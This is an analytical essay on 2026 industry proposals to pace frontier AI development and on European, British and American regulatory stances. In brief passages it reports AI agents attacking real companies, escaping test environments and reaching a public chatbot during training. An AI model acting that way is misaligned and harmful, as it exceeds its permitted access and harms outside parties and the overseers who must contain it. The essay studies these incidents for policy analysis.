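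OpenAI's leaders were discussing a slowdown before Amodei's essay appeared. On 6 September the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*, and gave one part of the essay to the pacing of recursive self-improvement. On 11 September Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Altman can't have got the idea from Amodei's essay, which was published the next day.

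### How other executives replied

Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control* reported that Altman agreed in writing "with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and backed access for independent evaluators. Three days after the essay, both men spoke at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, where Altman complained about companies that promise to be responsible only if others are, and said that "there should be no qualifier", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidias Huang diverges with CEOs of Anthropic, OpenAI on AI safety* (2026). Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026) treated this as a rebuke to Amodei, although Amodei had just made an unconditional commitment himself. The same article reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun private talks about a permanent industry safety body.

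Musk and Hassabis also voiced support. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as another supporter. They gave up nothing by doing so, and the accounts of their support mention no model that any of the three agreed to delay. Google seems to have kept up its pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but if the count is roughly right, Hassabis's support had no visible effect on Google's releases, much as his views on risk had little effect on its lobbying.

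Zuckerberg rejected coordination, writing that each laboratory has its own duty and its own reasons to train models no faster than it safely can, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that users would avoid agents that ignore their instructions and that companies already face liability for harm. He also said Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people, and that other companies could do the same instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. In August he had written that any policy delaying American releases by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead.

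Huang went further at Dreamforce, where he called safety "an engineering problem" and the choice between speed and safety a false one, according to TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'*. He said companies should run as fast as they can but pause if they feel out of control or doubt that a product is safe. He saw no need for new laws. A few days later, Dina (2026) reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang had put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

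The executives all thought that a company should hold back a model it believes is unsafe, but they disagreed about whether companies should slow down together and whether a law should make them. Even Zuckerberg called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted more of them, according to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. He didn't, however, promise evaluators the same access as employees.

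Zuckerberg and Huang are right that the market punishes some dangerous products. A business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files. But a customer may not notice, or care, if an agent does its job well while attacking somebody else's computers. Liability covers harm to outsiders only up to what the company can pay, and the botnet Amodei described might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The argument from incentives is therefore weaker for the disasters that the essay was about than for ordinary failures.

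### What the two proposals of 30 November would require

By the end of November the two companies most in favour of pacing had each published a more detailed plan. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a federal law, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

- Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
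- A government agency or a licensed outside body would test models and audit developers. Officials could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.
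- Models that reach a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and officials could stop the training or deployment of those that don't.

Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law. The powers he proposes are considerably stronger than those in the draft bill Anthropic circulated to Congress in October, which would have required an agency to persuade a court before blocking a model. It isn't clear whether criticism of the draft changed the company's mind or whether Amodei asks for more in an essay than Anthropic's lobbyists ask for in a bill.

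Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They argue that even an AI that shares human values could escape human control if nobody could understand what it was doing. They also want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which OpenAI says has become harder as the models improve.

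OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower figure is better. Pachocki admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 4,096. If the sentence is split into 6 tokens for one model and 12 for the other, the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2, although both predicted the sentence equally well. Pachocki also says that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's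 figures because they come from its own internal code.

The proposals differ most over enforcement. Amodei would give public officials the power to stop a company. OpenAI wants developers to agree on common standards, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the company doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal doesn't yet restrict anybody, including OpenAI. The omission doesn't mean that OpenAI opposes enforcement, since it had asked Congress for mandatory rules in September.

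Amodei's plan drew criticism from both directions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, complained that Amodei had thought about how to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable.

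### How the speed limit would work

The waiting period is the most original of the five parts of Amodei's plan, and the only one that directly limits how quickly models can improve each other. Anthropic has begun a trial of a much shorter version. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work.

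The effect depends on how long it takes to build a new model. The table shows how many generations a company could build in a year if it couldn't start on the next one until it was allowed to use the previous one.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

The 14-day rule slows the company by only about 7% if people still do most of the work and a generation takes half a year, but by almost three-quarters if AI cuts that time to five days. A 90-day wait would limit any company to about four generations a year, however good its AI became at research. The real effect would be smaller, because a company could begin the next model with older tools while it waited.

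The rule Anthropic adopted is therefore a small burden now and would become a much larger one if recursive self-improvement took off. Someone worried about runaway progress would design it that way. But because the rule is voluntary, Anthropic could drop it when it became too burdensome, as it dropped its promise to pause.

### What each company gave up

| Company | What it gave up | When | Size |
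|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Earlier release of its Muse assistant | Before the launch in September 2026 | Several months |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 2026 | "Real competitive cost", by its own account |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported in late September 2026 | One new flagship model |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks |
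| Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | Announced 30 November 2026 | 14 days for each model |
| Anthropic | General release of some models, and full internal use of one | Announced 30 November 2026 | Unspecified |

Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves. The main exception is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the press made public. According to *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), Moveable Feed's newsletter summary of the reports, OpenAI's researchers found risks during testing that were serious enough to stop the launch.

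Meta's delay is the hardest to count as a sacrifice. Zuckerberg said the company held back Muse for safety and security "because it was clearly the right thing for people and for us", and Meta did have its own reasons to wait. Muse is an assistant that acts on a person's behalf, so bad behavior would have hurt Meta's reputation and exposed it to lawsuits. After its release, Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store. Meta had also had its own warning. Punto Informatico reports that another of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, attacked a real company during an outside evaluation in early August.

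OpenAI's September pause is a similar case. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links it to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Any company whose agents kept escaping their test environments would have had to stop and repair the controls, if only to limit its legal exposure. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reported that demand for GPT-6 Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips not training a new model can serve paying customers, so the pause may have cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company with chips to spare.

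A model that attacks the wrong targets is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if nobody there had worried about catastrophe. Huang could fairly cite that decision and Meta's delay as examples of companies fixing their own products without a new law. The costs were probably real, but we can't infer from them whether the companies would have accepted a slowdown for models they considered safe to sell.

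Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January is better evidence. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei said the company postponed it to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, not because of any incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to this work from the teams that advance its models' capabilities. Mynavi News adds that dozens had already moved. Amodei says he will extend the delay if the results are not good enough by January.

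At the recent rate of progress, 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. In June only 0.3 points separated Anthropic's best scored model from OpenAI's, and the typical leader had kept first place for about seven weeks. The delay could therefore easily deprive Anthropic of a period in first place. That assumes the release slips by the full six weeks, but smaller research projects are continuing, and their findings may shorten the training that follows.

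The six-week delay is to the training of a model that was still far from release, but several headlines made it sound larger. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wrote that Anthropic was holding off the release of its next model. Anthropic separately postponed the general release of some finished models that didn't meet its standards, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic still had new models to sell, having launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

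Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. A competitor that stole the weights of its next model would have most of the model's value. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Finding so many gave it a good commercial reason to finish the repairs before creating its most valuable asset. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the chips and data for the new model would have been ready in November.

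Embedded evaluators could answer that last question, and Anthropic has started to work with some. But according to the blog thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given them the full access an employee has, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect. So for now, most of the evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice comes from Amodei's own statements.

### Was it publicity for the share sale?

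Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November. Amodei appeared at the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November, before the listing, and published his second essay 11 days later. In September, Karpf (2026) had noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing its listing while its chief executive called for restraint. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but didn't want to trust him with so much power.

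Calling your own product dangerously powerful is a good way to advertise it. The second essay also described how Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it wrote with Claude's help, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Anthropic's shares rose 5%, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. One day's movement after an unsettled first week of trading proves little, but investors apparently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster.

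The delay itself came at the wrong time to help sell shares, though. A company with that motive would have announced the delay before the sale, when a higher price would have brought in more money. Anthropic instead used that period to warn investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. The September essay fits the motive better, since it came when the company was trying to attract investors. But publicity for Anthropic can't explain why its competitors joined in. Altman had no reason to help a rival's share sale, and his own company's interest in pacing came first. OpenAI was also preparing a listing, so both companies may have wanted to look responsible, but that doesn't explain why Musk or Hassabis joined in.

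### Were they saving money together?

Training frontier models is very expensive, and each company does it largely because the others do. If they all slowed down, they could spend less and keep selling their current models. Amodei said at Dreamforce that even if development stopped that day, customers would be using only about 5% to 10% of AI's potential value. A company that believes this can expect to earn a great deal from the models it already has. OpenAI was also short of chips when Altman talked about a joint pause.

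This reading best explains Huang's position. Developers would save money that they would otherwise spend on computing, much of it on Nvidia's chips. Nadella's support fits it less well, because Microsoft sells computing power to developers, but Microsoft also buys chips and trains its own models.

Meta is the larger problem for this reading. It planned to spend $145 billion on computing in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*). Few companies had more to gain from an agreement to spend less, yet Zuckerberg refused one. OpenAI and Anthropic also each slowed down alone, although the reading predicts that no company would, because it would lose ground to rivals that kept spending. And if OpenAI used the idle chips to serve customers, it earned more but saved nothing.

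### Were the leaders protecting a lead?

At first glance, the developers' replies match their relative positions quite well. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were at or near the frontier and their executives favoured pacing, while Meta was behind and opposed it. Musk's xAI is the only one of the five that doesn't fit, because he supported slowing down even though xAI had been about eight months behind in April. He had also signed the 2023 pause letter when he had no model, so his support seems to depend little on his competitive position.

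In October, Meta released two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and Zuckerberg said in an interview that they had reached the frontier. Meta's own benchmarks support him, and the testing firm Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, was more cautious and called the models a "material jump" over Meta's earlier ones. If Zuckerberg had opposed pacing because it would keep Meta behind its competitors, he now had less reason to oppose it. He rejected it just as firmly in the same interview, though four weeks is a short time in which to reverse a public position.

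The companies' ranking also can't explain why the proposal appeared in September. Anthropic was already a leading developer in January, when Amodei thought slowing down was untenable. The waiting period in his plan would also burden the leader first, because it applies to models that greatly raise the level of capability. While the leader waited 60 to 90 days, a competitor could keep catching up with models that set no capability records. A leader interested only in profit should oppose a rule so close to a cap on capability. A legislature could define the threshold to cover followers too, but Amodei could have chosen a rule that suited a leader better.

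### Were they alarmed?

Alarm fits the timing better than the other explanations. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down between January and September, and both reasons he gave were events of that summer. OpenAI's leaders, whose own agents had carried out the attack, spoke about pacing before he did. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had no company to take public and no competitors to hold back, although many had a financial interest in their employers.

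Everyone saw the same events, but not everyone was alarmed. One of Meta's models had attacked a real company only weeks before Zuckerberg wrote that each laboratory could manage its own safety, and Huang sounded more confident in September than he had in August. Their earlier beliefs may explain this. In 2017 Zuckerberg had already called talk of an AI doomsday irresponsible, and someone who thinks the danger is small will see a break-in as a fault to repair. Their business interests could also explain it, since advertising and chips both sell better when AI spreads quickly, and we can't tell from the replies alone whether beliefs or interests shaped them.

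Alarm alone also doesn't explain which developers accepted delays. Executives at four developers endorsed pacing, but only the two developers whose main business is selling access to their own models reported delays in the months that followed. Hassabis may have been as worried as Amodei but had less control over his company. Musk did control his company, so lack of control can't explain why it reported no delays.

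## Did European governments resist binding rules to protect national champions?

In 2023, the European Union came close to adopting strict duties for foundation models, but the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with self-regulation. The usual explanation is that France was protecting Mistral and Germany was protecting Aleph Alpha, a start-up that the German companies SAP and Bosch had helped fund.

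### What Parliament asked for

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its draft sorted uses of AI by risk, so far more rules would have applied to software for screening job applicants than to a spam filter. It set few rules for general-purpose systems, which people could adapt to thousands of uses. In late 2022 the national governments, which amend EU laws together in the Council, agreed that some of the rules for high-risk uses should also apply to these systems. They left the difficult details to the Commission, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

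The European Parliament went further in June 2023 by adding Article 28b, which covered foundation models. These models learn from broad data and can serve many purposes. Their developers would have had to account to the authorities for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have had to tell people when content was made by AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Researchers at Stanford University found that existing developers mostly fell short of these requirements, so the article would have forced them to change their practices.

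Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated in private. At a meeting in November 2023, France and Germany asked for the approach to foundation models to be withdrawn, arguing that it would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German MEP, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he had left thinking the law had at most a 10% chance of passing.

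### The paper by three governments

Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks come from how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses. Developers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct. The only compulsory part would be a model card, a document describing what a model can do, its limits, and the results of tests for bias and security. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. If developers kept breaking the transparency rules during an observation period, the EU could then study the failures and design a system of sanctions.

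Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, called this a U-turn. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which Parliament was already asking for. If Voss was right, the two sides disagreed less about what developers should do than about whether those obligations should be enforceable.

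| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every general-purpose model | Account for foreseeable risks | Publish a model card | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| The most powerful models | No separate tier based on computing power | No separate tier | Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity |
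| Sanctions | Yes | None at first | Yes |

### Two start-ups and a former minister

Mistral was a few months old and had about 22 employees. Within just over two months of its founding, its representatives had met the head of the Commission department that handles digital policy, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the highest levels of the state act on it the next.

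Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, opposed regulating models themselves. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in November 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared models to the programming language C, which governments don't regulate even though people write malware in it. Governments do regulate engines, however, for example by limiting their emissions.

Mistral's best-connected lobbyist was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022 and a close ally of Macron. He became a co-founding adviser to Mistral and helped start an open letter in which about 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs and liability. He wrote that the rules on foundation models would effectively ban European language models. While still a minister in 2022, however, he had said, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation."

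His change of role is an obvious explanation, especially as his Mistral shares have reportedly earned him €23 million, but the proposal had also changed. In 2022 he supported AI regulation in general, whereas in 2023 he opposed a particular article that nobody had drafted when he was minister.

Aleph Alpha had similar access in Berlin. Between June and November 2023 it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the entire cabinet at a retreat. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications, not models, and the German government adopted the same argument.

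These meetings show that the governments were listening to the start-ups, but not where the governments got the argument. Microsoft had told the Commission in March 2023 to regulate "the risk of the applications and not the technology", and OpenAI had made the same case before that. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations. France and Germany would have heard the argument without Mistral and Aleph Alpha, though perhaps from people they were less keen to help.

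### Who did the compromise cover?

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. It put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's guidance, a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add models below the threshold because of their capabilities or number of users.

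The final threshold of 10²⁵ operations was reportedly a middle ground between the 10²⁴ that Parliament wanted and the Commission's 10²⁶, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024). At 10²⁶, the level that American states later chose, the heavier duties would have covered no known model. *The European Union AI Act*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, estimates that training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, twice the final threshold, and 8 × 10²³ for Meta's Llama 2, 8% of it. The same article says that no available model reached the threshold, which contradicts its estimate for GPT-4. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) suggested that Google's Gemini and one or two others might also qualify.

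Mistral's models were far below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Two days after the deal, the company published Mixtral 8x7B, which uses about 13 billion parameters for each token. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training a model of that size would reach 10²⁵ operations only after about 128 trillion tokens, roughly eight times as many as Meta later used for Llama 3.1.

In a further concession, developers of open-source models don't have to supply most of the technical documentation, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Of the models available in early 2024, the heavier duties would therefore have applied to GPT-4 and perhaps a few others from American developers, while Mistral's open models would have had the lightest duties. Mensch called the final law "perfectly manageable".

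### Was it about Mistral?

The outcome looks like a success for a government protecting its national champion. France named Mistral in the negotiations, and Meyer reports that other EU governments, most of which had no comparable company, supported rules for foundation models. These are the positions one would expect if a government's stance depended on whether it had a champion to protect.

Italy is the clearest exception, because it signed the joint paper without having a company like Mistral or Aleph Alpha to protect. It may have hoped to have one later, wanted cheap models for its manufacturers, or supported its two largest partners in return for help on something else.

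The paper's opposition to two tiers is even harder to explain. A government that wanted to burden foreign companies and spare its own should have favored a stricter tier for the largest models, since nearly all of them were American. But the three governments rejected an earlier idea for a code that would bind only the large providers. They feared that customers would trust smaller European companies less if they followed weaker rules, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. This fear still reflected concern for domestic companies, although it led the governments to turn down a competitive advantage for them. The governments may also have expected Mistral to build models large enough for the upper tier.

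French objections also started before France had much of a champion to protect. In early June 2023 the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called Parliament's text "excessive" and said he wanted European chatbots to develop, according to AI Business' *France*. Mistral was then only weeks old and had no model. Macron's public arguments were equally general. On 17 November he wanted the EU to regulate uses and avoid "punitive" rules, Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) reported. On 11 December, after the deal had removed most of what threatened Mistral, he still called the framework "not a good idea" and a risk to Europe's competitiveness, according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). He could have been bargaining over the details, which took weeks to settle. Margrethe Vestager,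 a Commission vice-president, replied that the Act would strengthen innovation by making the market predictable, ANSA (2024) reported.

A broader version of the champion explanation fits these facts better, in which France was protecting its chance of having an important AI company and Mistral was the best candidate. The joint paper similarly calls for rules under which "European players can emerge". But almost any government would like such a company, so this version would be compatible with resistance almost anywhere.

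The threat to Mistral may also have been smaller than its lobbyists claimed. In the Verfassungsblog article, which argues for stricter rules, the law professor Philipp Hacker cites a study that puts compliance at about 1% of the cost of developing a model somewhat smaller than GPT-4. The required summary of copyrighted material could have led to lawsuits that cost far more than the paperwork, but Mistral might even have gained from this requirement. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) suggested that a new company could stand out by respecting copyright from the start, and called it surprising that Mistral's three founders had signed the letter against the rules.

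Mistral's opposition doesn't show which explanation best accounts for companies' positions, because Mistral trailed the leaders, had its government's favour, and published weights, which makes some duties harder to meet. Aleph Alpha's opposition is slightly more informative. It sold access to closed models in 2023 and still opposed the rules, so publishing weights was not a necessary condition for a European start-up to object. Google and Microsoft, which were neither trailing start-ups nor European, also lobbied to weaken the same article.

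### Did Microsoft's deal with Mistral change French policy?

In February 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest €15 million in Mistral and distribute its models. The deal embarrassed people who had defended Mistral as a European alternative to American technology. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies were already negotiating it while Mistral was lobbying, and noted that the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The suspicion is understandable, but the investment doesn't prove the companies had an arrangement during the lobbying, and Mistral had plenty of its own reasons to oppose the rules.

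If France had resisted the rules mainly to keep a European company independent, Mistral's deal with Microsoft should have made it less willing to help Mistral. There is little sign that it did. A year later, at the AI summit in Paris, Macron was still promising to simplify Europe's rules. But the deal is a poor test of France's motives, because all 27 governments had endorsed the final text about three weeks before the deal was announced. Microsoft's investment was also small compared with the €105 million Mistral had raised in its first weeks, so France could reasonably keep treating the company as French.

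By January 2025 Mistral had become more important to Europe. Fortune (2025) reported that start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, and one of Mistral's board members described the company as "even more alone in Europe".

### Do businesses resist rules more where AI is stronger?

The champion explanation assumes that a country with a strong AI industry will face more pressure against regulation. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024, *Business and Politics*) tested part of this assumption using the 1,216 responses to the European Commission's public consultation of February to June 2020, held before the first draft of the AI Act. The study excluded anonymous responses and those from private citizens and organisations outside the EU. Companies and business associations submitted about 40% of the remaining 505.

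Respondents rated six possible harms of AI and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged each set of six, then estimated how the averages varied with the type of organisation and the strength of the country's commercial AI sector, as measured by an index covering start-ups, investment and listed companies.

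| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.60 | 4.72 |

Businesses were the least worried and wanted the laxest rules, though even they rated the requirements as important on average. Technology companies rated them 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger AI sectors. Businesses' predicted support for strict requirements fell from 4.4 in countries with the weakest sectors to 4.1 in those with the strongest.

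The country effect of 0.3 points is modest, smaller than the gap between a typical business and a typical academic institution. It held when the researchers controlled for factors such as national wealth and population. But the study measures what organisations wanted, not what their governments did. The consultation was also held more than two years before ChatGPT, when few people were thinking about foundation models, and organisations chose for themselves whether to respond. The study supports one step of the champion explanation, that businesses push harder for lax rules where the industry is larger. It doesn't show whether governments then give in, and the 2023 dispute is only one case.

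### Who signed the code of practice?

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission had arranged a voluntary code of practice to explain how developers could meet them. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Corporate Europe Observatory had accused large companies of weakening the drafts, and that the US government had also written to the Commission to object. Developers that sign the code can show compliance more simply, but the law applies whether or not they sign.

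Mistral signed the code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

Meta and Mistral both publish model weights, but that predicts only Meta's response to the code. Meta had a stronger reason to object in 2025 than Mistral did in 2023, because training Llama 3.1 took almost four times the EU's compute threshold, so the model had no open-source exemption. But Meta had never been enthusiastic about disclosure rules that open-weight developers could easily meet. xAI's choice matches its conduct in the United States, where Musk supported a bill on catastrophic risk and his company sued over a law requiring summaries of training data. Since the code is voluntary and the law applies whether or not a company signs,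 a signature shows at most that a company would rather cooperate with the Commission than argue with it.

Mistral's signature also didn't mean it had come to like the Act. In March 2025 Mensch had called the rules workable, though perhaps premature and too focused on technology, according to *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025). On 3 July, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (MLex, 2025) reported that Mistral had joined other large European companies in asking for a two-year pause. It signed the code within weeks. A company might well sign a code it finds acceptable while asking for the law to be delayed, especially if its main complaint is about its customers' duties.

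### Why did Europe delay its high-risk rules?

The next dispute was over those customers' duties. The AI Act puts its strictest general requirements on high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and safety equipment. An EU law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for some uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported.

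In 2023 France, Germany and Italy said that the law should regulate uses of AI because the risks lay there. If this had been their main reason for sparing models, they should have defended the Act's rules for high-risk uses. Yet the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed easing restrictions on industrial AI because other laws already cover many of the products, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The German industrial company Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator, warned that moving everything into separate sector laws would split the Act into twelve compliance systems.

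Germany's position fits the champion explanation quite well, if Siemens counts as a champion. The country's best-known AI start-up had faded, and the government now concentrated on the rules that affected its industrial companies, which had not declined in the same way. But Merz had replaced Scholz in 2025, and a conservative chancellor might have wanted lighter rules regardless of Siemens. There was also a practical argument for the delay, as the Commission had said in June 2025 that it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed for compliance were not ready in time.

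### Why does Britain have no frontier AI law?

Britain took extreme risks from AI more seriously in public than France did, and it had less to protect. It hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, at about the time France and Germany were opposing the European Parliament's rules, and set up a government institute to test frontier models. But the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he would not rush to regulate.

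According to French Tech Journal, Macron once envied the British their "great champions" in AI, the most important of which, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. No British-owned developer was near the frontier in the years that followed. If governments resist binding rules to protect national champions, Britain should therefore find such rules easier to accept than France does. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for the most powerful models but hasn't introduced any, and its September 2026 update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

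In February 2025 Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The refusal is limited evidence of resistance to restraint, because the declaration was not binding.

Britain may have avoided passing a law because it wanted to attract investment from American developers or stay on good terms with Washington. A government can have either motive without a domestic developer to protect. The EU, which did have a domestic developer to protect, adopted a binding law.

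## Does relative position explain the stances of the United States and China?

The United States has far more AI companies to protect than Britain or France, and its best models stayed ahead of China's from 2023 to 2026. The American government's stance still changed several times, sometimes within a single presidency, so being ahead doesn't explain the changes.

### What the US government asked for

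President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the closest the federal government came to binding restraint on frontier models. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. The order did not let officials stop a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

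| Date | Federal action | What it did to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden orders developers to report on their largest models | Added a binding disclosure duty |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | Removed the duty |
| February 2025 | The US declines to sign the Paris summit's declaration | Little, as the text was not binding |
| September 2025 | The US rejects central control of AI at the UN | Ruled out binding international limits |
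| December 2025 | Trump sets up a task force to sue states over AI laws | Threatened binding state rules |
| June 2026 | Trump orders a framework for working with frontier developers | Added voluntary measures |
| September 2026 | Trump rejects a slowdown, agrees to talks with China and signs an accord with six companies | Added more voluntary measures |

In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". At the UN Security Council that September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Senator Ted Cruz had tried to put preemption into the Republicans' budget bill, but senators of both parties objected, as Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* recounts, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In the December order,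 which followed that defeat, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge the states in court.

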